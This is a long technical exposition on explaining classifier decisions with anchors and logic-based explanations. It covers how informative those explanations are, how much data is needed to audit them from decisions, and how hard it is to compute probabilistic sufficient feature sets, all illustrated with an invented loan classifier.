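For the loan applicant, the result depends on which feature the method widens first. If it starts with income while debt is fixed at 2, income can fall to 4. Debt can then fall to 0 but can't rise, which gives "income at least 4 and debt at most 2", with 12% coverage. If it starts with debt while income is fixed at 7, debt can rise to 5. The income limit must then stay at 7, which gives "income at least 7 and debt at most 5", with 15% coverage.

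Neither box is the largest possible one, which is "income at least 6 and debt at most 4" and covers 16%. For any number b from 2 to 5, the rule "income at least b + 2 and debt at most b" covers the applicant and can't be widened without including a refusal. Widening one feature as far as possible before the next always leads to b = 2 or b = 5.

*Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) looks for the explanation that applies most broadly. They argue that a person usually wants only one explanation of a decision, and that the most general one is the most likely to seem sensible. For the loan applicant, the most general explanation would be the 16% box, which is a perfect anchor.

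This box also works for the applicant with an income of 6 and a debt of 4, who is on the decision boundary and so has no anchor by Mullins's definition. This applicant is at a corner of the box, and the classifier approves everyone in the box, including those on its edges.

The choice of the largest box depends on who applies to the bank, although the guarantee doesn't. If no applicant had a debt above 2 and incomes were still uniformly distributed, "income at least 4 and debt at most 2" would cover 60% of applicants, while "income at least 6 and debt at most 4" would cover 40%. The logic-based approach therefore requires a distribution only for choosing between several correct explanations.

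Minimality also matters less once intervals are allowed, because dropping a feature is the same as widening its interval to include every possible value. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* notes that the widening could start from all the features instead of from an abductive explanation. The features that didn't widen completely would then form an abductive explanation. The loan applicant's explanation is therefore nontrivial because the method selects larger regions over smaller ones, not because the set of features is minimal.

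## What a region reveals about the classifier, and who can check it

If the bank tells the loan applicant that it approves everyone with an income of at least 6 and a debt of at most 4, it makes a claim about 16% of all applicants. Anyone who believes the claim can rule out every classifier that rejects someone in that box. Günther and colleagues judge an explanation by which classifiers it rules out. But the applicant also needs a reason to believe the bank, which may prefer an explanation that makes it look fair.

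### Ruling out classifiers

Let F be the set of classifiers we consider possible before we learn anything about this decision. Once we know the observation's label, we can keep only the classifiers in F that give it that label, which Günther and colleagues call F_predict. The explanation may narrow this set further, to the set F_explain of classifiers for which the explanation is also correct. If the two sets are the same, the explanation is trivial.

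The tautological explanation, "we approved you because the classifier approves you", is trivial in this sense. It is faithful, but it is equally true of every classifier that approves the applicant. An explanation that ignores the classifier is also trivial. For instance, the bank could tell each applicant which of their two figures is larger, without running the classifier.

A nontrivial explanation can still be almost worthless. Suppose we know only that the classifier is a decision tree, and the bank reveals that no decision boundary passes exactly through the applicant's point. This rules out some trees with a threshold at an income of 7, but leaves similar trees with a threshold at 7.0001, which treat almost everyone the same way as the trees it rules out. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if F_explain is less complex than F_predict.

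### Fitting random labels

Their measure is Rademacher complexity, which expresses how well a set of classifiers can fit random labels. To calculate it, we draw n applicants at random and toss a coin for each, writing +1 for "approve" and −1 for "refuse". We then pick the classifier in the set that agrees best with the coins, and subtract the share of applicants on whom it disagrees from the share on whom it agrees. The complexity is the average result over all samples and coin tosses:

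Rₙ(F) = E[ max over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

Here σᵢ is the coin's label for applicant xᵢ, g(xᵢ) is the classifier's label, and E is the average. Günther and colleagues let g(xᵢ) be any score between −1 and 1, with its sign as the label, but plain labels make the arithmetic easier.

A set with only one classifier has a complexity of 0, because random coins agree with it half the time on average. If the set contains one classifier that approves everybody and one that refuses everybody, the complexity is 0.5 for two applicants and about 0.08 for a hundred. Decision trees of unlimited depth have the greatest possible complexity, 1, however many applicants we draw, because a deep enough tree can give each applicant a separate leaf and so match every coin.

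### Anchors with exceptions

The rule "income at least 5.25 and debt at most 4.75" has a precision of 95% for the loan applicant. Suppose we know this, and know otherwise only that the classifier is a decision tree of some depth. (A tree can't reproduce the slanting boundary of the loan classifier exactly, but it can come as close as we like.)

If we draw 1,000 applicants, about 226 fall in the rule's box, and the coins refuse about 113 of those. A deep tree can enclose each of the 113 in its own tiny box and refuse applicants there. These boxes can take up as little area as we like, so to bring the exceptions to exactly 5%, the tree can also refuse applicants in another patch of the rule's box that contains none of the sample. The tree then matches all 1,000 coins, and the rule's precision is still exactly 95%.

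The same construction works for any number of applicants and any coin tosses, so the complexity is 1 before and after the explanation. Günther and colleagues use this argument to prove that an anchor with a precision below 1 is never informative about trees of unlimited depth. Even a precision of 99.99% is not enough, because any positive share of exceptions leaves room for finitely many tiny boxes.

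They conclude that explanations of this kind provide no tangible information about a complex classifier. For anchors, that is too strong in the ordinary sense of "information". Every tree compatible with the rule approves 95% of the applicants in the box, whereas knowing only that one applicant was approved leaves almost any approval rate possible. The rule would therefore help someone betting on a new applicant from the box. Rademacher complexity doesn't reflect this, because we choose the tree after seeing the sample and can always place the exceptions on the sampled applicants. The proof does show that the rule guarantees nothing about any particular group of new applicants, however large.

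### Trees of limited depth

The result changes if we know that the tree is small. In the extreme case, the tree has a single threshold. Suppose the same rule has a precision of 95% for this tree, and our applicant, with an income of 7 and a debt of 2, is approved. We then draw one other applicant, with an income of 7.01 and a debt of 2.01, and the coin comes up "refuse".

A tree with one threshold can separate these two people only if the threshold falls between their incomes or between their debts. In the first case the tree refuses everyone with an income above about 7, and the rule's precision is 37%. In the second it refuses everyone with a debt above about 2, and the precision is 42%. Neither tree is compatible with a precision of 95%, so the explanation rules out every tree that could otherwise match this coin.

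The general proof by Günther and colleagues follows the same plan. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves. The proof places the sampled points close together and alternates their labels so often that a tree needs every leaf to fit them. All the tree's thresholds then lie in a small part of the region, so the outermost points determine the label of nearly everything else. With suitable coins, the tree that fits the sample gives most of the region the wrong label, which contradicts the stated precision.

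Such a sample is very unlikely, but it only has to be possible. The smaller set of trees never does better than the larger one on any sample, so if it does worse on even one kind of sample, its average is lower. For each maximum depth, the anchor is therefore informative once n is large enough, even if it has exceptions.

A developer could use this by disclosing the tree's depth along with the anchor. Günther and colleagues recommend such disclosures, and find it hard to imagine that current post hoc explanations would satisfy the AI Act without them. The applicant would then have to trust both the bank's explanation and its description of the tree.

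### Perfect anchors

Perfect anchors with positive coverage are informative even about trees of unlimited depth. The proof needs only samples in which all n applicants fall inside the region and every coin gives them the opposite of the observation's label. An unrestricted tree can match those coins, but with probability one, a tree for which the anchor is perfect matches none of them.

For trees that output only a label, we can also calculate how far the complexity falls. On average, half of the sampled applicants in the region get the impossible label from the coin. For each of them an agreement turns into a disagreement, which lowers the result by 2/n. The expected number of such applicants is n times half the coverage, so the complexity falls from 1 to

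1 − coverage

whatever n is. (With scores instead of labels, the fall is half as large.) For the loan applicant, different regions give the following values.

| Region given as a perfect anchor | Coverage | Complexity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Income 7 and debt 2 exactly | 0 | 1 |
| The applicant and approved incomes with 7 as third decimal | 3.2% | 0.97 |
| Income at least 4 and debt at most 2 | 12% | 0.88 |
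| Income at least 6 and debt at most 4 | 16% | 0.84 |
| Largest disc inside the triangle | 17% | 0.83 |
| The whole approval region | 32% | 0.68 |

The calculation, like the proof, does not depend on the region's shape. Günther and colleagues state their result for boxes, but their treatment of counterfactual explanations supports this reading. If an explanation gives the nearest point with another label, every point closer to the observation must share the observation's label, and these points form a ball centred on the observation. They prove that this explanation is informative about unlimited trees as well. Most counterfactual programs return a nearby point with another label but do not guarantee that it is the nearest. Such an explanation reveals the label of one more point but no region, and is not informative.

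A simple shape therefore lets people use the information in a perfect anchor, because they can tell whether a new applicant belongs to the region, which they can't do for the gerrymandered region in the table. The shape doesn't create that information.

The calculation also applies to the logic-based explanations that fix features at exact values. "Income 1" has a coverage of 0, so it leaves the complexity at 1. Widening the value to an interval makes the explanation informative.

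### Prior knowledge and the reader

Whether an explanation is informative depends on F, and therefore on what the recipient already knows. An anchor is trivial to someone who already knows that the bank approves everyone in the box. Prior knowledge can even reverse how perfect and imperfect anchors rank in informativeness.

Suppose we know that the bank approves applicants whose income minus debt is at least some number t, but we don't know t. From our applicant's approval, we can infer that t is at most 5. The perfect anchor "income at least 6 and debt at most 4" shows that t is at most 2, but t could still be any lower number. The 95% rule has exceptions, and its precision lets us determine t exactly. Income minus debt is never below 0.5 in the rule's box, and any increase in t above 0.5 lowers the rule's precision, so only t = 2 gives the exact precision we observe.

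Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition separates informative explanations from uninformative ones but does not measure how informative an explanation is. They also leave out the human recipient, and treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. They argue that a local explanation inevitably restricts what the classifier can do at other points, because the methods in use all examine its behaviour there. This is their reply to the possible objection that a local explanation should give the reason for one decision and need not reveal anything about the rest of the classifier.

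They consider one explanation at a time, but claim that several uninformative explanations are still uninformative together. Anchors provide a counterexample, because two rules can be informative about unlimited trees together even though neither is on its own. The precisions of "debt at most 2" (70%) and "debt at most 2 and income at most 7" (4/7) imply that both boxes contain the same number of refusals, equal to 6% of applicants. All the refusals in the debt strip must therefore lie where income is at most 7, and the classifier approves practically everyone in the rest of the strip, who make up another 6% of applicants.

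That inference requires exact precisions, which the theory assumes are known, but an outsider has to estimate them from cases. If 10,000 applicants fall in a box and the bank approves them all, we can be 95% confident that the precision is at least about 99.97%. No number of approvals can show that it is exactly 100%, and for trees of unlimited depth, only a precision of exactly 100% is informative.

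### Auditing from decisions and explanations

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study what outsiders can check when they don't trust whoever provides the explanations. They imagine a company that uses a classifier to screen job applications and wants its decisions to look fair. The company controls both the classifier and the program that explains it. The auditor, who may be the applicants themselves or an organisation acting for them, can only pool what the applicants received. This gives the auditor a random sample of cases, each with its label and explanation, but no way to submit new cases.

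As before, each explanation is a region with a simple local classifier, and an anchor's local loss is its share of exceptions. The auditor wants to know how often the explanations are bad, and chooses a threshold γ for this. The explainability loss is the share of observations whose local loss reaches the threshold:

L_γ = P(local loss at x ≥ γ), with x drawn from the distribution of inputs

An average of the local losses would hide the important difference between small losses in every case and large losses in a few. Suppose one company's anchors all have 5% exceptions, while another's have none in nine cases out of ten and 50% in the tenth. The average is 5% for both, but with γ set at 10%, the explainability loss is 0 for the first company and 10% for the second.

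An explicit region greatly helps an auditor, who can test it on any applicant who falls inside, including those who received a different explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues, by contrast, compare inputs that received the same explanation. But there may be no applicant in the region to test. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define a method's locality, λ, as the smallest coverage among all the regions it produces, and prove that an auditor needs an amount of data roughly proportional to 1/λ.

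### The lower bound

The auditor's estimate may miss in two ways, each with its own tolerance. It may treat the threshold γ as slightly higher or lower than it is, by a factor of 1 ± ε₁, and it may be wrong about the share of bad explanations by ε₂. Let ε be the larger tolerance. For any auditor and any sufficiently small λ, there is a classifier with box-shaped anchors of locality λ for which the auditor misses these tolerances with a probability of at least one third if the number of cases is at most

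c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. The result holds for almost any distribution of inputs with at least one continuous feature.

An observation always agrees with its own anchor, so every anchor looks perfect in a sample with only one case per region. With a second case in each region, an auditor can pool the results and find that 5% of the second cases disagree, but this rate is the same for both companies above. To tell the companies apart, the auditor needs at least two cases in the same region besides the original observation. Two such cases will both disagree about 0.25% of the time for the first company and 2.5% of the time for the second.

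Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct classifiers that are much harder to tell apart than these two companies. Fewer than m cases in a region provide no information about which classifier is in use, where m grows in proportion to 1/ε.

The exponent in the bound comes from waiting for m cases to fall in one region, much as in the birthday problem. It takes 23 people to have an even chance that two share a birthday, and 88 to have an even chance that three do. With 1/λ equally likely regions instead of 365 days, the number of cases needed grows like (1/λ)^(1 − 1/m), which gets close to 1/λ when m is large.

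### The upper bound and a case with twenty features

They also describe an auditor that succeeds. It divides the sample into two parts and uses the second part to test the explanations given for the first. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of cases it needs is at most

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

For a threshold of 5% exceptions and an ε₁ of 0.1, the second term is 250,000 if every region covers at least 16% of inputs.

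Now suppose a classifier uses 20 independent, uniformly distributed features, and an anchor keeps half the range of each. No single condition is very restrictive, but the box contains only (1/2)²⁰ of the inputs, or about one in a million. The second term rises to about 42 billion.

Most groups of users could not run even a modest test of one such anchor. A simple test of 95% precision requires 59 cases without an exception, and about 62 million people would have to apply before 59 of them fell in the box. For a rule that halves only three of the features and leaves the other 17 free, 472 applicants would be enough on average. The number of conditions therefore matters more than the number of features, so short rules are easier to test as well as easier to read.

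Neither bound is meant as a practical estimate. The lower bound has a very small constant (the proof uses 1/2592) and concerns the worst classifier and explanations of a given locality. Locality is also a worst-case measure, since one tiny region is enough to lower it.

For example, if every applicant to the loan classifier receives the largest sufficient box, the locality is zero, because the boxes shrink to nothing for approved applicants near the sharp corners of the triangle. The upper bound then gives no guarantee. Yet only about one approved applicant in 2,000 has a box that covers less than 1% of applicants, and an auditor who ignored those boxes would misjudge the overall share of bad explanations only slightly.

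### Tables and images

Sometimes a region must be small for its explanation to be accurate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which all the inputs lie on three spheres, one just inside another, with one label on the middle sphere and another on the other two. Each explanation is a ball with a linear classifier inside it. For a point on the outer sphere, any explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the inputs, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one input in a billion.

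The example also applies to Mullins's balls, because a linear classifier whose boundary lies outside the ball gives every point in the ball the same label. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that one can construct similar examples for boxes.

They think anchors can be useful and possible to audit for tables with few features, partly because the search is designed to maximise coverage. They are much more sceptical about images, because hardly any real photograph looks like the altered pictures the method uses. The region therefore contains an extremely small share of real photographs, and an auditor with a collection of them would have none to test the anchor on.

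They conclude that users without access to the classifier can never guarantee that such explanations are trustworthy, and that a third-party auditor would need more access. An auditor who could submit invented cases would not have to wait for real ones. For the box with 20 features, the auditor could invent 59 applicants who meet all the conditions and run the classifier on them. But the result would be about invented applicants, who may differ from the real ones in the box.

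Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that even a successful audit would leave some questions open. There are two correct explanations for refusing the mortgage applicant who failed the identity check and whose answer contradicted the land register. A bank that preferred not to discuss its use of the register could always give the failed check as the explanation, and that explanation would still pass an audit of precision.

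### Learning the average label of every region

In *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026), Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues treat the same task as a prediction problem. Every observation has a neighbourhood, which can be any set that contains it, such as the box of its anchor. A learner uses a sample of labelled cases to predict the average label in the neighbourhood of each new observation. If approval is 1 and refusal is 0, the average label in an approved applicant's box is the anchor's precision. Bressan and colleagues point out that their results apply directly to auditing anchors.

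If the sample contains other members of the observation's neighbourhood, their method returns the average of those members' labels. If there are none, it predicts the observation's own label from other isolated cases. How often the sample will contain enough neighbours depends on the size of what they call independent sets, in which no observation lies in the neighbourhood of another. If no independent set has more than k members, the observations whose neighbourhoods have a probability of at most λ make up at most a fraction 2λk of all inputs.

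For example, suppose the neighbourhoods are the 2,048 leaves of a decision tree. An independent set can contain only one observation from each leaf, so k is 2,048. Leaves that each cover at most one input in a million can then account for at most 0.4% of inputs. A few tiny regions do little harm to the learner, although a single one would ruin the locality.

Bressan and colleagues prove that the task is possible exactly when two numbers are finite. One is the size of the largest independent set on which the possible classifiers can produce every combination of labels. The other is the size of the largest independent set in which, for some possible classifier, every observation has a neighbour with the opposite label. The amount of data needed is roughly proportional to the sum of the two numbers divided by the permitted error. Many small, separate regions make these numbers large, which supports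 Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's pessimism about anchors in high dimensions.

The theorem is strict because the learner has to succeed for every distribution of inputs. In the loan example, the largest sufficient box for the applicant with an income of 8 and a debt of 6 is "income at least 8 and debt at most 6", and for the applicant with an income of 9 and a debt of 7 it is "income at least 9 and debt at most 7". Neither applicant lies in the other's box. The same holds for any two applicants on the decision boundary with debts above 4, so all such applicants together form an infinite independent set. If the classifier could be anything and all applications might come from that part of the boundary, no fixed amount of data would be enough. When applicants are spread evenly over the square, the probability that one falls there is zero.

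Bressan and colleagues prove that the task can be impossible even for a learner who knows every label in advance, because the averages also depend on how common the different inputs are. An auditor who has the loan classifier's formula still needs data on the applicants to calculate the precision of "debt at most 2". The greater access to the classifier that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend is therefore not enough to check a claim of 95% precision. The formula alone does let the auditor check the claim that the bank approves everyone with an income of at least 6 and a debt of at most 4.

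## Whether exceptions are allowed, and over which inputs

The 95% rule, "income at least 5.25 and debt at most 4.75", covers 22.6% of applicants, compared with 16% for the best rule without exceptions. Whether the extra coverage is worth it depends on who the exceptions are, and on whether an input that nobody submits should count as an exception.

### Where the exceptions lie

A precision of 95% means that the classifier refuses 5% of the people who meet the rule, but the risk of refusal is not the same for all of them. All the refusals are in the corner where income is below 6.75 and debt is above 3.25. Only about a tenth of the people who meet the rule are in that corner, and the classifier refuses half of them. It refuses everyone with an income below 6 and a debt above 4, such as an applicant with an income of 5.5 and a debt of 4.5.

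The refusals gather near the decision boundary because the search selects for greater coverage. It moves the sides of the box outwards, and once the box crosses the boundary, further expansion uses up the 5% allowance for exceptions. The rule therefore misleads people close to the boundary, who are also the most likely to consult it, since an applicant with an income of 9 and no debt has little reason to worry. If the label regions were more fragmented, the exceptions could instead form a pocket in the middle of the box, and the rule and its precision would look the same.

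### Extra conditions can lower precision

Suppose the bank adds the condition "income at most 7.5" to the rule. The loan applicant, with an income of 7 and a debt of 2, meets this condition. The area of the box shrinks from 22.56 to 10.69, but the box still contains all 1.125 units of refusals. Precision therefore falls from 95.0% to 89.5%, and the longer rule misses the threshold.

If a rule has no exceptions, the classifier approves everyone in its box, and therefore everyone in any part of the box, so a reader can ignore whatever else they know about a case. If a rule has exceptions, other facts about a case can change the chance of refusal. Of the people who meet the 95% rule, the classifier refuses 5% overall, but 10.5% of those with an income of at most 7.5 and 24% of those with a debt above 4.

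### Searching for counterexamples

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, tested how often anchors are strictly sufficient. They trained boosted trees on five datasets about people's incomes, loans and criminal records. For every distinct record, they ran the anchor program, then used a solver to search the whole feature space for an input that satisfied the anchor's rule but received a different label.

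An anchor can cover inputs that the classifier labels differently. For example, a classifier of zoo animals labels a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor is that the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. (The dataset records the pit viper as toothless.) A toad in the same dataset also meets these conditions, but the classifier labels it as an amphibian. An exact explanation for the pit viper has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

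The table gives the results for the five main datasets. Ignatiev and colleagues obtained the exact explanations by repairing anchors that had a counterexample and removing unnecessary conditions from the others.

| Dataset | Records | Anchors with a counterexample | Average conditions in an anchor | Average features in an exact explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 5,579 | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
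| Lending Club (loans) | 4,414 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 778 | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Ignatiev and colleagues conclude that most of the explanations are inadequate, but a rule fails their test if it has even one counterexample anywhere. The definition of an anchor allows exceptions, and the 95% loan rule would fail this test too. The results show that most of these anchors aren't strictly sufficient, but Ribeiro and colleagues never claimed they were. The results don't show how many exceptions each rule has.

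The paper also reports that LIME's explanations had fewer counterexamples than anchors on four of the five datasets. This comparison favours LIME, because Ignatiev and colleagues had it use as many features as an exact explanation. LIME's explanations were therefore usually longer than the anchors, and fixing more features leaves fewer inputs that could be counterexamples.

### Counting the exceptions

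*Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, 2019) measured how many exceptions anchors have. The researchers used binarized neural networks, whose weights and neuron outputs are all −1 or 1, so a logical formula can describe the network exactly. They combined this formula with one for the anchor and one for the permitted inputs. A counting program then estimated how many inputs satisfied the combined formula and how many of those had the observation's label. Dividing the second number by the first gives the anchor's precision when all permitted inputs are equally likely.

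Narodytska and colleagues checked anchors for 300 records from each of three datasets. The anchor program reported an average precision of about 99%. The precision they found by counting inputs differed from the reported figures by an average of 13 percentage points for the loans, 25 for recidivism and 34 for incomes. They conclude that the program tends to overestimate precision. When they counted only inputs that differed from the observation in at most half of the features outside the rule, the average differences fell to 8, 21 and 20 points.

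The counts are approximate. At the settings used, the counting program guarantees only that a count is probably within a factor of 1.8 of the true count, but Narodytska and colleagues cite typical errors of about 4%, which are small compared with a gap of 34 points.

Both checks date from 2019 and cover fairly small classifiers for tabular data with at most 21 features. Their percentages may not hold for larger classifiers or other kinds of data.

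### Inputs that never occur

The anchor program takes the values of features outside the rule from real records, whereas the count gives every combination of values the same weight. Because the two measure precision over different inputs, the gap between the reports and the counts doesn't necessarily mean that the program estimated badly.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested anchors on held-out real records from the same three datasets. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, depending on the dataset and the classifier. The comparison is indirect because none of their classifiers was a binarized network, but it suggests that many of the counted exceptions are combinations of values that seldom occur in real records.

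Some of these combinations are impossible. The income dataset records both marital status and role in the household, so an exact method may treat a husband who has never married as a counterexample. No such person exists, so this counterexample can't make the rule fail in practice. Yet Narodytska and colleagues describe every combination of features in an example from this dataset as plausible.

Exact methods can exclude such inputs by adding constraints to the formula, so that the solver ignores anything that violates them. *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) uses constraints in a similar way for explanations like LIME's. One of the paper's classifiers predicts whether a bank's clients will open a term deposit. The constraints require that a client the bank has never contacted has no recorded outcome from an earlier contact,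 and that a student is unmarried and under 35. For one client, adding the constraints replaced two of the five most important features, both of which concerned earlier contacts.

A constraint on the inputs can make a condition in a rule unnecessary. Suppose lenders never let anyone owe more than half of their income. Income minus debt is then at least half of income, so "income at least 4" guarantees approval with no condition on debt. An exact method with this constraint would leave debt out, and its rule would fail for an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 4. The guarantee is only as reliable as the constraint, and the constraint about students is false for anyone who returns to university at 40.

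Suitable constraints may not be available for some data. Narodytska and colleagues accept, for example, that it may be impossible to describe the set of valid images with a logical formula.

There is also a case for counting inputs that are merely rare. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, point out that when there are many features, a dataset contains only a negligible fraction of the possible inputs. An explanation fitted to those inputs may miss feature interactions that appear only in other inputs. This is a good reason to look beyond the data if the aim is to understand the classifier's logic, but it matters less if the aim is to predict what will happen to the people who actually apply.

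### How the distribution decides what is sufficient

If a rule may have exceptions, whether it counts as sufficient depends on the distribution of inputs. For example, if everyone with an income above 7.5 moved to another bank, the precision of the 95% rule would fall to 89.5%, even though neither the rule nor the classifier had changed. Adding the condition "income at most 7.5" to the rule would lower its precision by the same amount.

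A very local distribution has the opposite effect. If the altered inputs all stayed within 1.5 of the loan applicant's income and debt, the classifier would approve them all. The empty rule would then have 100% precision, so the search would return it, as though neither income nor debt mattered.

With images, the altered inputs can be quite strange. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a network labels a photograph "beagle", and the anchor consists of several patches of the dog. The altered pictures keep only those patches of the original, and they include dogs without legs, dogs under water or in the sky, and a dog with a human body. The network still labels them "beagle" with more than 90% confidence.

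These pictures show which parts of a dog the network can do without. They reveal much less about how it labels ordinary photographs, since another photograph of a beagle won't contain the same patches. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that realistic alterations are still hard to find in some domains. They say their altered images gave some insight but can't be used to compare explanations across images.

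Dasgupta and colleagues instead use the distribution of inputs that arise in practice. They define the local sufficiency of an explanation as the probability that an input it applies to has the same label as the observation. For an anchor, this is its precision under the data distribution. A rule can therefore be good enough for one population but not another. For example, explanations of an animal recogniser might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America, but not in Australia.

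Dasgupta and colleagues tested this dependence by splitting the income dataset into two populations. The first had about three-quarters of the lower earners and a quarter of the higher earners, and the second had the rest. They measured how often people with the same explanation also had the same label. Among four explanation methods, anchors scored highest in the first population, at 93%. In the second, SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features, scored highest, at 89%. This measure differs from precision, but the change in ranking supports their advice to test explanations on the population that will receive them.

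Dasgupta and colleagues compared two anchors for one person in the income dataset, one with a required precision of 50% and the other with 95%. On the test data, the anchor with the 50% requirement already had a precision of 95%. The anchor with the 95% requirement had a precision of 98%, but it applied to only 1,690 people instead of 7,438.

### Sets of features with a stated probability

Some researchers keep the logic-based form of explanation and allow exceptions. They look for a set of features S that determines the label with at least a given probability δ when the other features vary at random. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) calls this a δ-relevant set and makes all inputs equally likely:

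P(f(z) = f(x), given that z has the same values as x for the features in S) ≥ δ

If δ is 1, this is the guarantee that an abductive explanation provides. If δ is lower, it resembles the definition of an anchor, except that the conditions fix exact values and the aim is to use as few features as possible. For Boolean features equally likely to be true or false, using the fewest features is the same as maximising coverage, because each fixed feature halves the region.

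The usual argument for allowing exceptions is that exact explanations are too long. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, cite psychological research suggesting that people can handle only four or five interacting variables at once. In their invented loan example, guaranteeing approval takes six conditions, but using just two of them, on income and debt-to-income ratio, gives an error of only 2%. Exact explanations do get too long for some classifiers, averaging nine features for German credit.

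Allowing exceptions doesn't always make an explanation short. The mortgage classifier approves applicants who passed an identity check and whose answer about owning a home matches the land register. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally likely, fixing any two features of an approved applicant leaves only a 50% chance of approval, so an explanation must fix all three features to meet any δ above 50%. Ribeiro and colleagues give a similar example from the income dataset: a person close to the decision boundary has an anchor with nine conditions.

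### The difficulty of finding the smallest set

*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) proves that deciding whether any set of at most k features reaches δ is NP^PP-complete for classifiers described by Boolean circuits. The problem is hard because there may be an enormous number of sets to choose from, and checking even one of them involves counting how many inputs keep the label.

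Sampling helps with the counting. If we accept either answer for a set whose probability is slightly below δ, a random sample can usually settle whether a particular set is good enough. This puts the problem in an easier complexity class, although choosing among the sets is still hard. The anchor search benefits from the same kind of tolerance.

Wäldchen and colleagues also show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a set of features whose size is within a factor of d^(1 − α) of the smallest possible, for any positive α, where d is the total number of features. Returning all the features comes within a factor of d whenever at least one is needed, so a fast algorithm can guarantee little improvement on that.

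For a decision tree, the counting is easy because one can add up the leaves' shares. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that the decision problem for trees is therefore in NP, and conjectures that finding the smallest set is NP-hard. Koriche and colleagues credit Arenas, Barceló and colleagues with a 2022 proof of hardness.

### Smaller sets that a single pass misses

Finding a set with no unnecessary features is a weaker goal than finding the smallest possible set. When exceptions are allowed, a single pass of the deletion algorithm no longer guarantees this, because fixing a feature can lower precision.

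Suppose a mortgage applicant passed the identity check but was refused because the answer was yes and the register entry was no. Suppose also that δ is 70% and all eight kinds of applicant are again equally likely. If the algorithm frees the answer first, the chance of refusal falls to 50%, which is below δ, so it fixes the answer again. The same happens when it frees the register entry. It can then free the identity check, because the answer and the register entry together guarantee refusal.

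The pass ends with two fixed features, although none are needed. The classifier refuses 75% of all applicants, so fixing no features is enough to reach 70%. The pass does not find this because it tests the other features while the successful identity check is still fixed.

Repeating the pass would free the remaining two features here. In general, repetition leads to a locally minimal set, from which no single feature can be removed, though several might still be removable together. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) proves that one can find a locally minimal set in polynomial time for decision trees and several other families of classifiers. For these families, it is also feasible to find a set that contains no smaller qualifying set, using a solver for NP problems.

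### Guarantees for most observations

The hardness results concern the worst case, but Blanc, Lange and Tan, in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021), seek a guarantee for most observations. According to Koriche and colleagues, one can build an explanation from the observation's path through a decision tree that closely imitates the classifier. For most observations drawn uniformly at random, the features tested on that path determine the label with high probability.

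For example, suppose the features are Boolean and the tree disagrees with the classifier on 1% of inputs. The leaves where they disagree on at least 10% of the leaf's inputs can together contain at most 10% of all inputs, because otherwise the total disagreement would exceed 1%. So for at least 89% of observations, the tree gives the classifier's label and the path has a precision above 90%. The remaining observations may include all the hardest ones.

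This requires a tree that is both accurate and shallow enough to give short paths. Koriche and Bounia note that explanations with the existing guarantees for arbitrary classifiers are larger and less precise.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran instead use a weighted sum of at most k features as the explanation. The region contains every input with the same sum as the observation, so a change in one feature can offset a change in another. Although their inputs are Boolean, the loan applicant illustrates the advantage, since fixing income minus debt at 5 covers a whole line of approved applicants, whereas fixing both features covers a single point.

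Minimising the share of exceptions is still NP^PP-hard for neural networks. They therefore minimise the sum's average squared error as a prediction of the label, scaled so that a wrong label counts as 1, and prove that

share of exceptions ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × average error

Here σ controls how close the altered inputs stay to the observation. Each feature keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), so the factor in the formula is the reciprocal of the probability that all k features stay the same. With five features, the factor is 32 if all inputs are equally likely (σ = 0) and about 1.3 if σ is 3. But with σ at 3, each feature changes less than 5% of the time, so the tighter guarantee is mostly about inputs almost identical to the observation.

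Koriche and Bounia look for a single set of features for the whole classifier and maximise its average precision over all observations. Unlike the precision for one observation, this average never falls when we add a feature. In the mortgage example, fixing the result of the identity check lowers precision from 75% to 50% for refused applicants who passed the check, but raises it from 25% to 50% for approved applicants and from 75% to 100% for those who failed the check. The average rises from 62.5% to 75%.

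Their algorithm finds a nearly optimal set by running the classifier on inputs it selects. If the size of the set, the number of values per feature and the required accuracy are fixed, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of features. The proof assumes that the features are independent and that every value can occur, so impossible combinations count again. A set that predicts the decision well on average can do badly for one person. For example, the identity check alone predicts the decision no better than a coin toss for anyone who passed it.

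### Evidence for a particular use

If the bank presents its rule as a promise, refusing even one person who meets the conditions breaks it. The best evidence that the rule holds is an exact search for counterexamples, using constraints the bank has checked against its applicants. If the search finds a counterexample, someone who knows the field must judge whether such a person could apply. The toad was easy to judge because it was already in the data.

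If the bank only wants to forecast how many applications will succeed, a few exceptions do little harm. It needs to estimate precision from recent applicants, and to estimate it again whenever the mix of applicants changes. To advise individuals, it should also measure precision separately near the edges of the rule. Even a modest sample from the corner of the 95% rule would be enough to show that the classifier refuses about half of the people there.

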